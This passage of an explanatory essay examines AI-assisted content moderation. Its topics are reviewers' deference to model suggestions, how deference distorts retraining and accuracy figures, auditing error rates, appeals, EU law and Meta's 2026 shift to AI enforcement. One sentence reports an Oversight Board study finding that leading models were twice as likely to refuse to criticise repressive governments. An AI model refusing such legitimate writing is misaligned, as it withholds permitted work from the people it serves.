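Pairing strict software with flexible moderators works only if the moderators readily overrule the software. If they mostly accept its recommendations, what the company intended as a strict first screening becomes the final decision.

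Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions affect people's labels. They had 410 crowdworkers sort quotations from community discussions into themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main test, the overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40 percent when people worked alone. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, it was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions.

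The suggestions also changed what people found in the data. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of 200 quotations, while those who saw the suggestions found it in 19. The people with suggestions were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. A company that adds recommendations to save time may therefore lose independent judgement without saving any time.

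Themes in a conversation are open to interpretation, so perhaps some people changed their labels because GPT-4 had detected something they had missed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from a model, in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, a different model split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

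| | No help | Three possible answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. An oversight system needs people mainly for the questions the model gets wrong. When the list included the right answer below a wrong first choice, people seldom picked it. On one set of questions they did so only 11 percent of the time, although they couldn't see the model's ranking. Shi and colleagues' comparison was observational, so differences between the groups of people may account for some of the change.

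Explanations may not help either. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the model was wrong about a claim, people who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than they would have unaided. The same happened when they saw the verdict with the model's confidence. People presumably find a mistake harder to reject when it comes with a good argument.

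Most of the people in these experiments were not moderators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker deference, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Crowdworkers have little stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. An experienced volunteer on a drug forum probably wouldn't change her mind about a dangerous dose because a model disagreed, but a contractor with a few seconds for each post is in a position much more like the crowdworkers'.

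Deference can also help users when the recommendation is better than the reviewer's first impression. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People working alone showed five biases towards the more powerful party. Suggestions that participants believed an AI had written reduced or removed most of these biases, but made one worse and introduced another. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from the judgements of real moderators, so the experiment shows what good suggestions can do but gives little evidence of how often a model would produce them.

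### How deference spoils the corrections

When a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, one post is decided wrongly. If the company then trains the software on that decision, the mistake can also affect later posts. Suppose the software recommends removing 1,000 posts, of which 800 break the rules. The other 200 are news reports that quote a threat, which the rules allow. One group of reviewers decides before seeing the recommendations, and another group sees them first.

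| | Decide first | See the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| News reports that reviewers rescue | 150 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Real violations that reviewers wrongly release | 40 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| Software's apparent accuracy | 81% | 91% |
| Software's real accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| News reports with the label "remove" | 25% | 60% |

The second group makes the software look much more accurate, because the company measures accuracy by how often reviewers agree with the software. Schroeder and colleagues found the same effect in their experiment. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases.

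If the model learns the share of each label, shown in the last row of the table, it will give such news reports a score of about 0.25 after training on the first group's decisions and 0.60 after training on the second's. At a threshold of 0.50, the first model now keeps the reports, but the second still recommends removing them. If the second group's reviewers again keep 40 percent of them, 60 percent of the new labels will again be "remove", and the mistake could persist through any number of rounds of retraining.

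More generally, if reviewers rescue a share c of some kind of acceptable post, the model will go on recommending its removal as long as

1 − c > threshold.

At a threshold of 0.50, reviewers have to rescue more than half of these posts to correct the model. At 0.10, the strict threshold in the earlier example, they have to rescue more than 90 percent, which even the independent reviewers in the table would fail to do. A company with a stricter threshold therefore depends more on reviewers who are willing to disagree with the software.

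Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation avoids most of this. They can then read the recommendation and revise their decision, and the company can log both versions. The first is better for training, but the second may be better to apply to the post, since the software will sometimes catch a reviewer's mistake. A company that can't do this for every post could do it for a random tenth and retrain only on those decisions.

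Another option is to show reviewers what the recommendation has overlooked instead of the recommendation itself. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, train a language model to pick such facts out of a text. They define the value of a fact as

expected result of the best decision with the recommendation and the fact − expected result of the best decision with the recommendation alone.

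By this measure, a fact has no value if it would never change the decision. If the software has scored a post highly because it contains a threat, telling the reviewer about the threat adds nothing, but telling her that the words come from a court report might help. In controlled tests that included a moderation task, Guo and colleagues found that this kind of help improved people's decisions. The method still relies on a model to select which facts to point out to the reviewer, so a company would need to check what the model leaves out.

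### What a correction should record

Even an independent correction may lead the company to change the wrong thing. Suppose strict software blocks a video of a street vendor complaining about a city official, and a moderator releases it. If the log entry is only "released", it would fit any of the explanations in this invented table.

| Moderator's reason | What was at fault | What the company should change |
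|---|---|---|
| The software took a dialect word for "stall" to mean "protest" | The model | Add the video, with the right label, to the training data |
| The caption says the scene comes from a television drama, but the software received only the sound | The information the model received | Give the model the caption |
| The manual bans all criticism of named officials, and complaints about services should be an exception | The rule | Ask the policy team to decide on the exception |
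| The video is risky, but popular enough to be worth keeping | Nothing, or the company's weighing of risk | Keep the label "risky" and review the threshold |

Retraining on the video is right only for the first reason. If the model never receives the caption, training it on the release will just make it more lenient towards similar videos that are not from a drama. If the rule is at fault, the model applied the manual correctly, and the company should settle the rule before it changes any labels. Otherwise the model will follow an exception that moderators can't find in writing.

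A useful correction records the moderator's reason, any context the software lacked, whether the moderator blames the model or the rule, and whether they saw the software's recommendation before deciding. Moderators won't always identify the fault correctly. For example, a moderator may assume that the software ignored a caption that it never received. Somebody with access to the model's inputs should therefore check a sample of the corrections.

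All this takes time, and the extra work can discourage people from making corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. Those who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark it. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A demanding form may therefore discourage careless corrections as well as good ones.

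Requiring moderators to write an explanation only when they overrule the software may make the log less useful for retraining. If they can agree with one click, the log will contain too many agreements, as it does when moderators defer to the software. A fairer form would take the same effort either way. Moderators could choose a reason from a short menu whether they agree or disagree, and write a fuller explanation for a random sample of both.

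Whether people catch a mistake also depends on its type. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that were wrong under the task's rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen. A bonus for the most accurate people made no meaningful difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures. If moderators behave similarly, they will mostly correct obvious misreadings, and a company could easily conclude that its software applies the rules well when reviewers have just missed the mistakes.

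The log should also record which version of the rules applied. If the policy team does allow complaints about city services, every earlier decision to remove one becomes a misleading training example, even though the moderator followed the manual. Unless the company relabels or excludes those decisions, the next round of training will teach the software the rule that moderators just persuaded the company to drop.

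## Checking the system once it is in use

A company that trains its software carefully and keeps good records of moderators' corrections may still not know how many posts the system gets wrong in a typical week. After Meta changed its models and workforce in 2026, its employees and press office gave very different accounts of the results, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

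### Meta in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems once it had seen them "consistently perform better" than its current methods. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and lowered the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. Meta also said they worked in the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

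In June, the Financial Times reported Meta's plan to have language models handle over 90 percent of review requests for some types of content. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the figure as a share of staff, but other accounts give it as a share of requests. The two shares could differ, because if the models take the easy requests, the ones left for people will take longer on average.

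Staff had also been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. That makes any test result harder to interpret, because a test of Gemini is a poor guide to the mistakes Muse Spark will make.

In August, Reuters used internal documents to describe a wider plan to reorganise Meta around AI agents. Its investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that the plan unravelled after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed. Meta had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 percent, as Stan (2026) also reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. The company cut about 10 percent of its staff in May and cancelled a second round of cuts planned for November.

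The plan covered the whole company, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation, but one finding is relevant to measuring success. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220 percent in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36 percent. Serious technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40 percent. A count of what AI systems produce can evidently grow much faster than the benefit.

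On 25 November, the Guardian published Meta employees' accounts of "skeleton teams" and of AI systems that handled nuance badly, particularly outside English. Harrison Dupré reports that employees also said users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI systems made an average of 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content". It added that the systems found 10 percent more actual violations.

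Employees who handle complaints mostly see failures, so they may overestimate how common failures are. Meta's figures could correct for that, but only if people know how the company produced them.

### What the 13 percent figure leaves open

The "humans" in Meta's comparison could be contractors who have seconds for each post or policy experts who have an hour. Software that does better than hurried contractors would be an improvement, but that wouldn't show it could replace the experts who cleared the speech in Pakistan's parliament.

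The mix of posts also matters, because Meta gave an average. Suppose human reviewers get 10 percent of posts wrong in every language, while the software gets 8 percent wrong in the large languages, which make up nine tenths of the test, and 15 percent wrong in the rest. The software's average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent below the human rate. Meta's claim and an employee's complaint that the software was much worse than people in smaller languages would both be true.

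Somebody also had to decide which answers were correct. It can't have been the reviewers in the comparison, because they would then have been scored as making no mistakes. More senior staff seem the most likely judges, but Meta doesn't identify them in its statement or explain whether they saw the software's decision first. If they did, some of them probably deferred to it, which would make the software's score too high. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, which heise online reports included decisions on appeals. A test based on similar decisions would count a model as correct when it repeated the same misjudgements.

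Finally, "mistakes" could mean wrongful removals alone or every wrong decision. The table applies both readings to an invented test of 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules.

| | Human reviewers | Software, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | Software, if "mistakes" means all wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 700 | 770 | 770 |
| Missed violations | 300 | 230 | 230 |
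| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 118 |
| All wrong decisions | 400 | 317 | 348 |

On the narrower reading, which Meta's wording slightly favours, the software is better on both counts, so nobody has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. On the broader reading, the software finds 70 more violations but wrongly removes 18 more posts, so it is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrongful removal is less than about four times as bad as a missed violation. A moderator on a forum that exists to share safety advice might well think a wrongful removal is worse than that.

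Meta's earlier claims were also hard to check. In 2025 it wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. It also announced that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated this, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. A company that removes half as much content will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its judgement hasn't improved.

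The November figure is more modest than the 60 percent in the March announcement, which came from one kind of violation. But it is an average, so it can't show that the systems are consistently better, which was Meta's condition for using them.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check is to draw some of the software's removals at random and have people judge them again. Suppose the software removes 100,000 posts in a month and 5 percent of the removals, or 5,000, are wrong. An audit of 1,000 removals would find about 50 mistakes, with a 95 percent margin of error of

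1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of removals, so 1,000 reviews would tell the company about as much if it had removed 100 million posts.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit of this kind, which the company uses to estimate its enforcement precision. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. So about nine in every hundred removals on Facebook, and eight in every hundred on Instagram, were mistakes.

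That figure and Meta's statement that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content in late 2025 could both describe the same performance. If the company removes 100 of every 10,000 posts and nine of those removals are wrong, the mistakes make up 9 percent of removals and 0.09 percent of posts. The larger figure is more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

The published precision covers decisions by software and reviewers together, so it can't show whether the software does better than reviewers, as Meta claims. To test that claim, Meta would have to report the two separately and account for the harder posts that reviewers may get.

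Quarterly totals can also hide brief faults. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. If wrongful removals doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3 percent. A small daily audit would catch such a fault much sooner.

An audit of removals can't find missed violations, so the company also has to sample posts that the software left up. This takes far more work because so few of those posts break the rules. If reviewers check 1,000 low-scoring posts and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 30,000 missed violations among ten million such posts. The company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that score just below the threshold, provided it weights the results to account for this. But it also needs a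 large sample of posts that the software considers safe, because some of these may contain coded insults.

Meta has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, which makes large samples cheaper to label. But the model that measures violations may miss the same content as the model that removes them. A coded insult that both models misread would stay online and be left out of the estimate. People should therefore label at least part of the sample without the model's help.

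In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. Some of that fall could come from a new way of measuring, because three months into the period Meta had said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measurement. Labelling the same set of posts with the old and new methods would show how much.

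### Blind double review

Auditors make mistakes, and these can greatly distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 removals in the sample are wrong, and an auditor misjudges 5 percent of posts. She recognises about 47 of the 50 wrong removals but also objects to about 47 of the 950 correct ones. She therefore reports an error rate of about 9.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

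A second auditor, with a third to settle disagreements, largely solves this. If each auditor independently errs on 5 percent of posts, the majority errs on 0.7 percent, and the audit finds an error rate of about 5.7 percent. Meta says it "may" have two people review a sample and a third break the tie. But extra auditors won't help with mistakes they all make, such as misreading a post because none of them knows the dialect.

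The auditors also shouldn't know what the software decided. A sample that consists entirely of removals gives this away. If 5 percent of the removals were wrong, and the auditors deferred to the software on half of those but made no other mistakes, they would report an error rate of 2.5 percent. The company can prevent this by mixing in posts that the software left up. Meta's description of its method doesn't mention this step.

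The tie-breaking vote also hides disagreement between auditors, because it turns a split decision into a plain "correct" or "incorrect". A company should publish its precision figure together with how often the first two auditors disagreed. If they disagreed on one removal in five, a precision of 91 percent depends partly on who cast the third vote.

Even a flawless audit of this kind measures only whether a removal followed the company's rules. If a rule bans all nudity and the software removes a photograph that teaches people the symptoms of an illness, the audit counts the removal as correct, even if a moderator would have made an exception. To find out whether the system reflects moderators' judgement, a company has to ask auditors both whether the post broke the rule and whether it should have come down. If the answers differ more and more often, that would suggest value misalignment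 in the rules themselves, which improving the software's precision would not fix.

### Results by language and community

An audit large enough to measure the software's error rate across a whole platform is usually too small to measure it in any one language. If the company divides 1,000 reviews equally among 20 languages, each gets 50, and the margin of error around a 5 percent error rate grows to about six points. The audit could then easily miss a language where the software makes twice as many mistakes.

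Getting the original margin of error in every language takes 1,000 reviews per language, or 20,000 in total. If two auditors each spend five minutes on every post, the work takes about 3,300 hours, roughly a month for 21 people. The harder part may be finding auditors who know the language well, especially after a company has cut back the contractors who did.

Meta samples posts in several languages and says that it is confident in its global estimate. But a representative global sample can hide a high error rate in a small language. If 9 percent of removals in other languages are wrong, a language with 0.5 percent of all removals and a 40 percent error rate raises the global rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Covering the languages of 98 percent of people online also does not show that the software works equally well in all of them.

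The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language. The requirement covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Urdu or Amharic.

Some failures are also too specific to show up when results are broken down only by language. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the words "6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike. A system that ignores the emoji will miss such posts, but one that always treats it as antisemitic will remove harmless posts about packed lunches. CyberWell also wants companies to check usernames, comments and audio separately, and to check whether accounts with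 large followings are treated more leniently.

CyberWell campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its examples are mostly missed violations. A group that defends political speech would bring examples of wrongful removals. A company that collected test cases only from groups like CyberWell would probably end up with software that removed too much.

Political posts may also be worth checking country by country. In *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, Constantin (2026) reports that an Oversight Board study found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. A model might refuse to write such criticism without removing other people's, or the reverse. An audit could settle whether the software treats governments differently when it moderates by giving it posts that differ only in the government they criticise.

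### What appeals can and can't measure

Appeals cost a company less than audits because users select the cases, but this also makes appeals a poor measure of error. In the example above, the software wrongly removed 5,000 of 100,000 posts. Suppose that users appeal a tenth of those removals, along with 2,000 removals of posts that did break the rules, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The reviewers would reverse 500 of the 2,500 removals appealed, and the appeals would miss the other 4,500 mistakes.

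| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 500 ÷ 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 500 ÷ 2,500 | 20% |
| Mistakes found by a random audit | about 50 ÷ 1,000 | about 5% |

The true rate is 5 percent, so one appeal figure is ten times too low and the other is four times too high. A company could quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one without either misreporting anything.

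Both figures can also change when the software hasn't. If the company made the appeal form harder to find and only 2 percent of those wrongly affected used it, successful appeals would fall to 0.1 percent of removals. The system would seem to have improved only because its decisions had become harder to challenge. Meta's employees say it has become harder to get a mistake fixed, so a fall in successful appeals there would be weak evidence of better decisions.

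Using appeals to compare moderation accuracy across communities is risky, because users who don't speak the language of the appeal form, or who fear drawing attention to themselves, will appeal less often. A group with many wrongful removals and few appeals could appear to have the most accurate moderation on the platform.

Appeals are much better for finding particular faults. A sudden rise in appeals from one region can reveal a new mistake within hours, before the next audit. Users can also explain what they meant, which an auditor would otherwise have to guess. A cluster of successful appeals over one image is a good reason to check whether the image belongs in a matching bank.

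People in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe is independent and certified under the Digital Services Act, and it covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). It also accepts complaints about posts that a platform has left up. According to Euronews (2026), in the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and overturned the platforms' decisions in 70 percent of the 1,400 cases it reviewed about reported hate speech that had stayed online.

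An independent reviewer disagreed with the platforms in most of these cases, which is a good reason for each company to audit a random sample of the hate speech reports it rejects. People brought these cases because they felt strongly that the platform had made a mistake, so the result doesn't mean that platforms get 70 percent of all hate speech decisions wrong. The figure also combines several platforms' decisions and covers a period that ended in the month when Meta announced its new systems.

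### What European law requires

European law doesn't require a person to examine every removal. Vargas Penagos (2025) explains in *Platforms on the hook?* how two laws together lead to this result.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. Vargas Penagos argues that this covers moderation, because a user's post is personal data and removing it enforces the contract between the user and the platform.

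A company can't avoid the rule just by putting a person at the end of the process. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated score already counts as a decision if it plays "a determining role" in the final outcome. By the same reasoning, removing content would count as an automated decision if the reviewer almost always followed the software's score.

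However, the GDPR allows automated decisions when another EU law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos finds that the Digital Services Act meets both conditions for moderation. Platforms must disclose their use of automation in their terms, in their annual reports, and when they explain to a user why they restricted a post. Vargas Penagos adds that a right to human review of every decision could defeat the purpose of automating moderation, because of the cost and the number of reviewers needed.

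The law is stricter about complaints. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to run a free complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain if a platform restricts their post or leaves up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Software rejected the appeal over the video from Al-Shifa Hospital based on a classifier score, which this rule now forbids within the EU.

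Meta announced in March that people will keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The European rule is broader, since it also applies to a complaint about a single deleted comment. The EU's AI Act adds no further duty here because it requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk, which don't include content moderation.

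### A reviewer without time or authority

Article 20 doesn't specify how closely people must be involved. "Supervision" could mean that a qualified person reads each complaint, or that one manager watches a dashboard while software decides thousands. "Not solely" could describe a careful second decision or a single click on "confirm". Vargas Penagos concludes that rubber-stamping doesn't necessarily satisfy EU law, but that the law sets no rigid requirements for how people must take part. A platform with a weak process could therefore argue that it complies.

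It is much harder to argue that such a process serves the rule's purpose. Vargas Penagos cites Griffin and Stallman, who think that human involvement under the Act should mainly improve the system and give users decisions with a proper, understandable justification. A contractor with 15 seconds for each complaint can't improve the system or justify a decision properly.

A reviewer with enough time may still lack the authority to correct a mistake. Suppose a user complains that the software removed a news report quoting a threat, and the contractor's manual has no exception for news. The reviewer may agree with the user and still have to reject the complaint. She needs to be able to pass the case to someone who can make an exception or change the rule, without losing pay or damaging her accuracy score.

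If Meta's figures are right, its software makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, so requiring a hurried person to review complaints could make decisions worse, and could well do so for clear violations. But those figures are an average over all posts, which is weak evidence of who would do better on complaints, because people who complain aren't a random sample of users. They include many whose posts depended on context the software didn't have, and software that looks at the same post again with the same information will usually repeat its decision.

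A company can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgement. In the worked example, 500 of the 2,500 appeals deserved to succeed. If a blind audit finds this and the reviewers restored only 100 posts, they corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes they reviewed. The company can also add posts it knows to be acceptable to the queue, give some reviewers 20 seconds and others three minutes, and compare how many each group restores. If the reviewers with more time restore far more, those with less time aren't providing the safeguard that Article 20 was meant to create, even if a person makes every final decision.

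### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board has pressed Meta for this kind of evidence since the March announcement. In their reply, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that companies have neglected. They also warned that AI systems still have difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to audit the systems regularly on their actual performance and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

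On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asks how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when they should escalate posts to people, and how they perform in languages with little training data. It also asks how companies should handle appeals and how such systems should be tested and audited. CyberWell's comments about the juice box emoji were a response to this consultation. The Board plans to publish a report with guidance for the whole industry, but the report had apparently not appeared by early December.

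The Board's research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. This access could be very valuable, because the Board may be able to find out which reviewers Meta compared with its software, which posts it used and who supplied the right answers. But Meta funds the Board, and confidentiality may limit what the Board can publish. A report that gave error rates by language, with the size of each sample and the method of labelling, would let other people check its conclusions. If the Board published only its overall impression, readers would have to trust it much as they now have to trust Meta's 13 percent figure.
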